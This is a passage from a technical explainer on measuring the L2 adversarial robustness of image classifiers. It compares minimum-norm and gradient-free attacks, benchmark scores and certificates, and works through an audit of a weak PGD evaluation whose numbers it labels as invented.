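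The gradient step improves the direction even when the radius shrinks. From step 4 on, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. By step 14, the radius is 0.3006, within 0.2% of the true distance, and the classifier is still wrong. With the default 5% changes, each pair shrinks the radius by 0.25%, so the search is finer but slower.

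Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 steps could take the radius from 1 down to the smallest change possible in an image file. They compared DDN with Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using ordinary networks. The median distances were:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | DDN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.412 | 2.291 | 1.451 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
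| ImageNet | 0.398 | 0.266 | 0.323 |

Carlini-Wagner could use up to 90,000 iterations per image. On MNIST, the attack took 857 seconds to run on the 1,000 images, while DDN took 1.5 seconds. On ImageNet, it took over 35 hours and DDN took ten minutes.

DeepFool's lower median on ImageNet is surprising, but DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, and DDN was at a disadvantage because it rounded every image to whole brightness steps. An L2 distance of 0.3 spread evenly over a 299 by 299 colour image changes each value by only 0.15 of a step, which rounding would erase, so DDN had to make larger changes to fewer values.

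DDN still relies on cross-entropy gradients, so it can fail for the same reasons as PGD. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy at radius 1.5 was 69.9% under DDN with 1,000 steps. Adding Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool lowered it only to 67.3%, whereas the linear-region search by Croce and colleagues gave 25.8%.

### FMN: estimating the radius from the gradient

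Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), an attack by Pintor and colleagues, keeps DDN's changing radius but allows perturbations shorter than it. Forcing every perturbation to the full radius causes difficulties in sparse norms such as L1, because it stops the attack from exploring nearby perturbations. FMN works in sparse norms and in L-infinity by changing the projection. It steps along the normalised gradient in every norm, so its step isn't the steepest one in L-infinity.

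FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the margin between scores and sets the radius by three rules:

- Before the first success, the radius is the current length plus the estimated distance to the boundary, (s_correct − s_rival)/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of that gap.
- After a success, if the classifier is right at the current image, the radius grows by a fraction γ.
- If the classifier is wrong, the radius shrinks by γ, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

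Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so the swings around the boundary become smaller. From the original image in the two-pixel example, the first estimate is 3/10 = 0.3, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The two labels tie there, so a successful attack must go slightly further. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate may be too long or too short. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with an infinite radius, which lets the image move freely until it first fools the classifier.

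FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first searches along the line between that image and the original for an adversarial example near the decision boundary, then moves that example closer to the original.

This may explain the results that Pintor and colleagues got on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest perturbation. The median distance was 4.22 with Carlini-Wagner, 1.71 with DDN, 1.36 with FAB and 1.23 with FMN. The linear-region search had found adversarial examples within a distance of about 1.25 for half of its test images. So gradient attacks can find the nearby adversarial examples on this network, as long as they don't have to both start from its flat regions and stay close to the original image.

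When the gradient is small, FAB's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is large. Its step may therefore be long enough to pass the thresholds and reach a region where the gradients are useful, even though FAB doesn't start from a point in another class.

Across seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FMN had the smallest median L2 distance on five, tied on one, and lost to DDN on one. When each attack used one setting for all the images, FMN and DDN each had the smallest median on three networks and tied on the seventh. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions near the original images made FMN less effective on the network where DDN did best.

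They also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. At an L2 radius of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% and 66.2% of images, while PGD succeeded on 61.7% and 61.4%. The minimum-norm attack found more adversarial examples even though PGD targeted that radius from the start.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Researchers who propose a new attack usually test it on networks and budgets they choose themselves. AttackBench instead gives every attack the same budget of 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the network, so this allows about 1,000 gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, mostly with their default settings, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. They recorded the best adversarial example each attack found, even if its code returned a worse one.

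For every image, they take the shortest perturbation that any attack found. An attack's optimality compares the area under its own accuracy curve with the area under the curve for these best distances. The definition simplifies to

optimality = Σ max(ε₀ − d_attack, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d_best)

where the sums cover the images that the network first classifies correctly, and ε₀ is the largest of the best distances.

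Suppose the best distances for three images are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and an attack finds 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. Its optimality is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0)/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0), or 92%. The hardest image adds nothing to either sum, so failing on it doesn't lower the score. If the hardest image's best distance were 12 instead of 1.2, the same results on the other two images would give an optimality of 99.6%. An attack can therefore score 98% and still have a sizeable error at the radius an evaluator cares about. The score also measures closeness to the best distances found by the attacks in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum.

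### The L2 ranking

On CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first with an average optimality of 92.9%. A version of Auto-PGD that targets several wrong labels in turn scored 92.2%, a primal-dual method called PDGD scored 91.7%, and FMN scored 90.8%. On ImageNet, DDN again came first, followed by the targeted Auto-PGD with 98.1%.

These are the scores on each CIFAR-10 network, using the best implementation of each attack:

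| Attack | Ordinary | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | Obscured gradients | Adversarially trained | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| PGD | 93.9% | 68.9% | 77.1% | 80.3% | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
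| ALMA | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 50.0% | 40.6% |

Auto-PGD reached its score through the radius search, in which ten runs shared one budget. A good fixed-budget attack can therefore match the best minimum-norm attack. It was slower, though, taking 709 seconds on the adversarially trained network compared with 278 for DDN. Plain PGD did much worse than both on most networks, so how an attack adapts its steps seems to matter more than which of the two problems it solves. Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

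The scores for individual networks are more useful than the averages. ALMA has the highest score on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks but does badly on two others. FAB would average 94% without the network that obscures its gradients. It fooled that network on 98% of images, but with perturbations far longer than necessary. DeepFool failed in the same way. Both attacks use the gradient to decide how far to move the image, while DDN and Auto-PGD use only its direction, which probably explains the difference in their results on that network.

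Carlini-Wagner's result is partly due to its budget of 2,000 queries, which had to cover all its searches for c. Rony and colleagues had given it far more.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. These are the mean CIFAR-10 scores for the best and worst working L2 versions of five attacks:

| Attack | Best version | Worst version |
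|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Original code, 92.9% | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 71.5% |
| FMN | Adversarial Library, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox, 88.3% | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 22.6% |
| PGD | Torchattacks, 83.0% | Adversarial Library, 54.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial Library, 81.8% | Torchattacks, 64.8% |

No library is best in every case. Some of the gaps come from default settings that suit one purpose but not another. The Toolbox's Auto-PGD uses five random starts instead of the original's one, so it runs out of queries before trying enough radii. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% and the Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used cross-entropy, while the library uses the difference of logits ratio.

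Rounding also affects the results. The Adversarial Library has two versions of DDN, one labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation". On the confidence-calibrated network, the NQ version scored 98.0% and the other scored 82.4%.

The lowest places in the ranking may be unreliable. Brendel and Bethge's attack, which starts from another image and follows the boundary, came last on several networks. On the ordinary network it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently never got past searching for a starting point. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, however, the same attack came within 9% of FMN's median distance on six of seven networks.

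At least one score also looks wrong. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made a single forward pass on the ordinary network and computed no gradients, so it can only have reported images that the network already misclassified. By the benchmark's definition, the attack's optimality should be about zero, but the table lists 66.2%.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Since different attacks fail on different networks, it makes sense to run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for dividing a fixed number of queries among the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly makes whichever addition raises average optimality most per query. An addition can be a new attack, a longer run, a restart or a run aimed at a particular wrong label. They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them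 on 13 others.

Their pool includes a new attack, APGDmin, which turns Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack without needing a separate run for each radius. It estimates the first radius from the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. The attack halves the step size at its checkpoints and returns to the best adversarial example.

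For L2, the procedure divided the queries like this:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 6,100 |
| APGDmin, difference of logits ratio | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 500 | 1,100 |

DDN and FMN were in the pool, but neither was selected for the L2 ensemble, although DDN leads AttackBench's ranking. An ensemble needs attacks that succeed where the others fail, so an attack with a good average may add little. ALMA, by contrast, is uneven, but its best results are hard to match.

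At the usual radii, the 12,000-query ensemble gave a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 test networks, and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. Most of that difference came from the ImageNet networks. On three of them, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the ensemble, from 31.6% to 27.4%, and from 31.4% to 27.5%.

Those three networks all had L-infinity training. On the four of the 30 networks that were trained only against L2 attacks, the ensemble and AutoAttack results differ by at most 0.1 points. This fits the pattern for PGD on MNIST. If a network was trained on L2 attacks and only one radius matters, there seems to be little reason to run other attacks in addition to AutoAttack.

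The attacks in this comparison didn't use the same number of queries, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds. On the network where accuracy fell to 15.5%, it used an average of 2,204 queries per image. But the 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy to 16.8% on the same network, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the largest query budget.

A full curve of robust accuracy against radius can also change which network looks better. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network that Maini and colleagues trained on three norms has a robust accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 70.3% for an L-infinity-trained network. Their curves cross at larger radii, and the first network has slightly more area under its curve. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

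They suggest using the smaller ensemble to screen new defences. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so an evaluator can reject a new network early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. The new network would also rank lower under the full ensemble, but it might still be more robust. The established network's curve is also an upper bound, and may be a loose one if that network hides its gradients. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so the ensemble could miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack would find.

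## Checking whether an L2 evaluation came close to the worst case

Different gradient attacks can miss the same adversarial examples, so an evaluator needs tests that would reveal this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected tests that would have revealed the flaws in earlier evaluations. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed measurements that automatically detect several common failures. Neither paper treats a clean result as proof that an evaluation is sound. Carlini and colleagues say there are probably completely ineffective defences that would satisfy their whole checklist.

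### Eight checks in order

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure every final perturbation | Some exceed the radius or the pixel range, or the failed ones are much shorter than the radius |
| 2. Plot the loss against the steps | The loss is still rising at the end, or doubling the steps breaks more images |
| 3. Raise the radius | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| 4. Vary the step length and add restarts | Accuracy depends heavily on the setting, or each restart keeps breaking new images |
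| 5. Count zero gradients | Any image has a zero or nearly zero gradient |
| 6. Run a minimum-norm attack | It finds perturbations within the radius where PGD failed |
| 7. Run a gradient-free attack | It breaks more than a handful of images that the gradient attacks missed |
| 8. Keep the worst result for each image | The combined accuracy is well below that of the best single attack |

Counting zero gradients requires computing only one gradient per image. Pintor and colleagues do this on ten images before running any attack, which avoids wasting a long run on a network with unusable gradients.

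### Checks on the PGD run itself

For the first check, the evaluator subtracts each original image from its perturbed version, computes the L2 norm and runs the classifier again. The units matter because many networks rescale pixel values before the first layer. If an attack works on values already divided by 0.25, its radius of 0.5 is only 0.125 in ordinary pixel units. Another common bug is to compute one norm for a whole batch. With 100 images and a radius of 0.5, each perturbation then has a norm of about 0.05.

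Pintor and colleagues judge the loss curve by tracking the best loss so far and measuring how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If it was 1% or more, they count the attack as unfinished. A 20-step run will often fail this test, because ten steps are half of the run. Doubling the number of steps, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is a more direct check. At least one of the doubled runs should keep the original step length, since the 2.5ε/T rule would halve it. Using too few steps can change a result completely. Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that had 48% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD and 0% against 100.

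Another check is to look for images where the attack found an adversarial example but later returned an image that the classifier labels correctly. In the original evaluations of two defences, this happened on 23% and 33% of the images. Saving the best image found during the run fixes this problem.

Raising the radius tests the attack because accuracy must eventually fall to chance. A perturbation of length √d/2, which is 14 on MNIST and about 28 on CIFAR-10, can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on grey images. On MNIST the limit is lower than 14, because the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, as Carlini and colleagues point out. This check would have cast doubt on the L2 PGD results for the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, which still looked robust at a radius of 4.5.

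Pintor and colleagues go further and remove the radius. The allowed set then contains images of every class, so an attack that still fails must have got stuck. They tried this with two versions of Auto-PGD on six published CIFAR-10 defences, and the unlimited attack failed on between 20% and 100% of images. They called all six evaluations unreliable.

That judgement looks right for one of the six and too harsh for another. On a network by Stutz and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 90% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Scionis and colleagues later tested what seems to be the same network, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. On a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on four or five images, but Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 64% to 65% on 100 images. That is close to the 61.9% that AutoAttack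 and a much larger ensemble by Scionis and colleagues both gave for a network by Rebuffi's team. So a failed unlimited attack is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't show how far off the measured accuracy is.

For step lengths, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε cover a wide range. If the longest one clearly wins, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking.

It helps to record how many restarts broke each image. If k images were each broken by only one of n independent runs, the next run should break about k/n new ones. With ten runs and 40 such images, the eleventh run should break about four more, so it is too early to stop. If every broken image was broken by most of the runs, further restarts of the same attack probably won't break many more.

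### Gradients that are zero or mostly noise

A network can appear robust because its gradients are zero, as happened with defensive distillation. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, a distilled network kept 95% accuracy under the original attack and 99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. When the attack used the network's scores instead of its probabilities, accuracy fell to 1%.

If part of a network, such as a step that compresses the image, has no useful derivative, the attack can run that part normally but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. This works when that part's output stays close to its input.

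A gradient can also point in a useless direction even when its length is normal. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. An average change of 10% or more suggests that the loss is too jagged for its gradient to guide an attack. One defence with such a loss had 67% accuracy in its original evaluation, but only 35% and 28% against two versions of Auto-PGD. Its accuracy fell to 9% when the attack averaged gradients over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, ran for longer and kept its best result. These experiments used L-infinity attacks on 100 images per defence, but the failures would affect L2 attacks in the same way.

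The threshold filters on MNIST could pass both tests. The gradient isn't zero, because the stroke pixels still affect the loss, and a random change of 0.001 is too small to raise a black pixel above the threshold. The remaining checks therefore need attacks that search differently.

### Comparing attacks image by image

The evaluator should compare the minimum-norm attack with PGD image by image, as well as by overall accuracy. Two attacks may each break 300 of 1,000 images but have only 250 in common, so together they break 350.

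Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient attacks, both on average and on nearly every image. They advise looking at what images have in common when only a gradient-free attack breaks them. On the MNIST network with threshold filters, the Boundary Attack broke so many images the other attacks had missed that the problem was obvious.

They also suggest trying random noise, with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. This is a weak test in L2. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary, well inside the radius of 0.5. Random noise of length 0.5 typically moves it only 0.5/√3072, or 0.009, towards the boundary, so crossing would take an 11-standard-deviation event. If noise succeeds where the other attacks failed, those attacks have a serious fault, but if it fails, that is almost no evidence that the evaluation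 came close to the worst case.

The last check combines the results by counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and PGD, a minimum-norm attack and a gradient-free attack break 300, 310 and 250 of them. If they break 360 different images between them, robust accuracy is 59%. Reporting only the best attack would give 64%, and averaging the three would give 66%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image method and warn against adding near-copies of one attack.

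### How the Boundary Attack walks

The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's final answer. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start it from an image of random pixels that the classifier already gets wrong, usually far from the original. It then repeats these moves:

1. Take a random step whose length is a small share of the current distance, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original stays the same.
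2. If the classifier is still wrong, move slightly towards the original.
3. If the classifier is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back and try another random step.

The first move slides the image along the boundary, and the second shortens the perturbation. If the perturbation starts with a length of 2 and each successful round shortens it by 1%, 100 such rounds would bring it down to 0.73.

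The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward steps when too many of them fail, and it has converged when their length approaches zero.

The Boundary Attack can work very well even though it uses little information about the network. Brendel and colleagues report squared errors, which convert to median L2 distances on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of 0.131 for the Boundary Attack and 0.152 for Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST the Boundary Attack did worse, at 1.68 against 1.31. Distilling the MNIST network raised the Boundary Attack's distance only to 1.81, but made a simple gradient attack fail completely.

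But it is very slow. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, it needed an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Running it to convergence on 1,000 images would take over a billion forward passes, so it makes more sense to use it on perhaps 50 or 100 images that survived every other attack. Brendel and colleagues also ran it ten times on one image and found that it settled in two different places at similar distances, so a few repeats are worthwhile.

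### How Square Attack moves its L2 budget

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a random search that uses the classifier's scores, which carry more information than the predicted label alone. It proposes a random change to a square patch of the image and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label.

In L2, the current perturbation is usually already as large as the limit allows, so the attack has to shrink it in one place to enlarge it in another. It picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one and adds its squared length to that of the other.

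Suppose the radius is 0.5, the first window holds a perturbation of length 0.2 and the second holds one of length 0.3. After the move, the second window is back to its original pixels and the first holds a perturbation of length √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The whole perturbation still has length 0.5. The first window also receives any budget that clipping to the pixel range left unused.

The attack mixes the old perturbation inside the first window with a new pattern. This pattern has two peaks, one brighter and one darker, that fade towards the edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful L2 perturbations tend to make large changes to a few pixels. The attack starts with a 5 by 5 grid of these patterns across the image.

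Over a run of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves the area of the windows eight times, most frequently near the start, but never makes them less than 3 pixels wide. If the first windows covered 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, they would be 10 pixels wide and would reach the minimum width after 1,000 iterations.

Each iteration takes one forward pass, so even a full run uses less than 1% of the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million forward passes. Because it makes large changes at once, it can step over a flat region where the gradient is zero. But it needs scores that respond to small improvements. If a classifier returns only the predicted class, or rounds its scores heavily, most proposals look equally good and the search stalls.

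### How the linear-region search works

Croce and colleagues search the network piece by piece. Unlike the two attacks above, this one needs full access to the weights, but it doesn't climb the loss. A one-pixel example shows what it gains. Suppose the correct label leads its rival by

1 − 5 · ReLU(δ − 0.3)

where δ is the change to a black pixel. At δ = 0 the gradient is zero, so PGD started there never moves. The network has two linear regions:

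- For δ up to 0.3, the ReLU is off and the lead is always 1, so this region contains no adversarial example.
- For δ of 0.3 or more, the ReLU is on and the lead is 2.5 − 5δ, which reaches zero at δ = 0.5.

Solving the problem in the second region gives the exact answer, 0.5, even though the gradient at the original pixel did not indicate it.

In a real network, keeping each ReLU in its current on or off state adds one linear inequality. The attack minimises the squared distance to the original image while satisfying these inequalities, staying within the pixel range and changing the network's decision. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program in which any local minimum is also the global minimum.

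The attack can't visit every region, so it selects regions near the best adversarial example it has found so far. It starts from the nearest training image of another class and moves in a straight line towards the original image until it reaches the decision boundary. Then it picks a random point near its current best example, works out which region contains that point and solves the program there. If the solution is closer to the original, the search continues from that solution. The attack keeps a list of visited regions to avoid solving one twice, and abandons a region as soon as the solver proves that it holds nothing better.

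Croce and colleagues typically searched 400 or 500 regions from each of 3 to 15 starting points. With three starting points, this took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours, and PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for a single radius. The largest network they attacked had about 2.9 million units. The method requires every part of the network to be piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, so it doesn't apply directly to networks with smoothly curved activations.

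None of these three attacks can replace PGD. The Boundary Attack did worse than PGD on the L2-trained MNIST network, where gradients were informative. The linear-region search matched or beat PGD in most settings, but on a similar L2-trained network at a radius of 2.5, it lowered robust accuracy only to 41.6%, while PGD with 10,000 restarts lowered it to 36.6%.

### AutoAttack in L2

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune anything. It runs four attacks in turn and drops each image as soon as one of them succeeds:

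| Attack | Effort per image | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | Breaks most vulnerable images cheaply |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted difference of logits ratio | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong labels | Finds labels that an untargeted attack ignores, and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong labels | Can leave the L2 ball and return |
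| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | Doesn't use gradients |

The number of queries an evaluation takes depends on how many images survive. The average query counts that Scionis and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 networks in L2 are consistent with just under 10,000 queries for each image that survives and about 200 for each of the others. Since 100 steps of Auto-PGD take 200 queries, the first attack seems to break most of the images that don't survive.

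Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and its known gaps support that description. Its standard version doesn't average over randomness, so it can badly overestimate the robustness of networks with noisy outputs. If a defence contains a step with no derivative, an evaluator may have to attack a version without that step and hope that the results also apply to the full defence. Pintor and colleagues did this with Auto-PGD for a defence that compresses images as JPEG files, and measured 51% accuracy with one loss and 70% with another. An attack that approximated the missing derivative reduced accuracy to 1%.

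The difference of logits ratio can also fail when all the scores are nearly equal, because its denominator is then close to zero. On one defence that rejects suspicious images, Pintor and colleagues measured 20% accuracy with this loss and 2% with cross-entropy. The targeted version uses the four highest scores, so it needs at least four classes.

In L2, AutoAttack also misses adversarial examples on ImageNet networks with L-infinity training, as the ensemble by Scionis and colleagues showed.

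AutoAttack's software now warns about randomness and zero gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also flags an entry if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss masked gradients, because Square Attack may fail on the same images for different reasons.

### Recent L2 results for RobustBench networks

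In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 robust networks, drawn from RobustBench and from the teams that trained them. These are the six CIFAR-10 networks with the highest L2 accuracy at a radius of 0.5, along with the results of their 12,000-query ensemble:

| Network, by first author | Trained against | AutoAttack | 12,000-query ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | L2 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
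| Augustin | L2 | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Sehwag | L2 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Wang | L-infinity | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Cui | L-infinity | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Engstrom | L2 | 70.3% | 70.4% |

They used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the figures may differ somewhat from the leaderboard's own. The selection is also smaller than the full leaderboard and may not include its current leaders.

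The order of the lower three networks depends on the attack. The Engstrom network is last of the six under AutoAttack but fourth under the ensemble, because the ensemble finds more adversarial examples for the two networks trained with L-infinity attacks. The differences amount to only a few images, but AutoAttack may rank networks slightly too high when it misses their L2 weaknesses.

ImageNet accuracies are far lower. At a radius of 3, the best of the ten networks, by Singh and colleagues, had an accuracy of 34.3% under AutoAttack and 31.3% under the ensemble.

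### Lower bounds from certificates

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose 61% of the test images survive every attack at a radius of 0.5, and a certificate proves that 48% have no adversarial example within that radius. The true robust accuracy is then between 48% and 61%, so the attacks missed adversarial examples for at most 13% of the images. The evaluator can use any remaining computation on that 13%. Both figures have to come from the same classifier, images, norm and radius.

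**Lipschitz networks.** A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If a classifier's vector of scores is L-Lipschitz in L2, a perturbation of L2 size ε changes the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε. An image whose correct label outscores every other label by at least m therefore has no adversarial example closer than m/(√2·L).

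With L = 1, a lead of 1 certifies a radius of 0.71. For an ordinary network, multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L, but it is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, and a lead of 1 then certifies a radius of only 0.0007. Networks designed for certification keep each layer's factor close to 1.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses the same reasoning for a network that converts an image into a set of features and picks the class of the nearest stored example. If the nearest example of the correct class is 3 away and the nearest example of a wrong class is 5 away, the features can move by 1 before the two distances could become equal. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most 4, no change to the image with an L2 norm below 1/4 can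 change the predicted class.

Khan and colleagues encourage this limit during training by adding random noise to the images and penalising any excessive stretching they find. They call the resulting robustness empirical because sampling can miss the directions in which the network stretches most. Random noise is a weak attack in L2 for the same reason.

**Randomised smoothing.** This method builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the correct label wins with probability p above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than

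σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 90% of the time is safe within 0.32, and certifying the customary CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 takes a probability of about 97.7%.

The program has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the correct label, the largest radius it can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 0.95. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so comparing it with a PGD result for the original network wouldn't show how much PGD missed.

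**Exact verification.** For a small ReLU network, a solver can treat each ReLU as either on or off and rule out whole groups of regions at once. It either finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists or runs out of time. If the network is too large for this, an evaluator can train a small one in the same way and measure how often PGD misses adversarial examples that the solver finds, although the rate may differ for the larger network.

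Certificates are most informative near the radius the network was trained for. Croce and colleagues tested networks trained for provable L2 robustness at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They chose larger radii for their attacks because tight bounds already left little uncertainty at the training radii. At the larger radii, the attacks gave different results. On one MNIST network at a radius of 2.5, accuracy was 20.2% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, 16.6% under Carlini-Wagner and 7.8% under the linear-region search.

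For most networks with ordinary adversarial training, available certificates cover few or no images at the usual radii. A wide gap between the two bounds is then mostly due to the weak certificate and gives little information about the attack.

### Auditing a report with only 20 steps of PGD

Suppose a report describes a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks. It says that the network classifies 880 of 1,000 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 74.0% "under 20-step L2 PGD at radius 0.5". It doesn't give the step length, the starting point or the loss.

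A reader without access to the network can take 74.0% as an upper bound on robust accuracy for these images, provided the perturbations were within the radius. An auditor who has the network and the code can run the checks. All the numbers below are invented, but the faults occur in practice.

| Change to the evaluation | Newly broken images | Images still robust | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
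| Original report | – | 740 | 74.0% |
| Longer steps | 112 | 628 | 62.8% |
| 100 steps instead of 20 | 8 | 620 | 62.0% |
| Ten restarts | 5 | 615 | 61.5% |
| Margin loss | 7 | 608 | 60.8% |
| Minimum-norm attack | 9 | 599 | 59.9% |
| Square Attack | 1 | 598 | 59.8% |

The auditor first measures the L2 norms of the perturbations. In the failed attacks, the norms are at most 0.157, which is the farthest the attack could move in 20 steps of 2/255. Somebody copied that step size from an L-infinity attack. Because the attack started at the original image, it never searched most of the L2 ball, which has a radius of ε = 0.5. With a step size of 2.5ε/20, or 0.0625, the attack succeeds on 112 more images.

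The loss is still rising after 20 steps. With 100 steps of the same length it levels off, and using 200 steps causes no further images to be misclassified. Raising the radius to 1, 2 and 4 lowers accuracy to 26%, 2% and 0%, so the attack doesn't get stuck at larger radii.

Step sizes of ε/10 and ε/4 gave nearly the same accuracy. Ten restarts broke five new images, and only two images were broken in exactly one of the ten runs, so another run would probably break no more.

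Twelve of the surviving images have gradients shorter than 10⁻¹⁰, because the network is extremely confident about them. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lets the attack succeed on seven of the twelve. A minimum-norm attack then finds perturbations shorter than 0.5 for nine other images.

Square Attack breaks 215 images in all, far fewer than PGD, and only one of them is new. The auditor also runs the Boundary Attack on 50 of the remaining images and finds no adversarial examples within the radius. One would expect both results if the gradients are informative.

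The auditor has no certificate for this network, so the lower bound on its robust accuracy is zero. A fair correction to the report would state that robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is at most 59.8% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and would list the attacks, their settings and the number of images each one broke.
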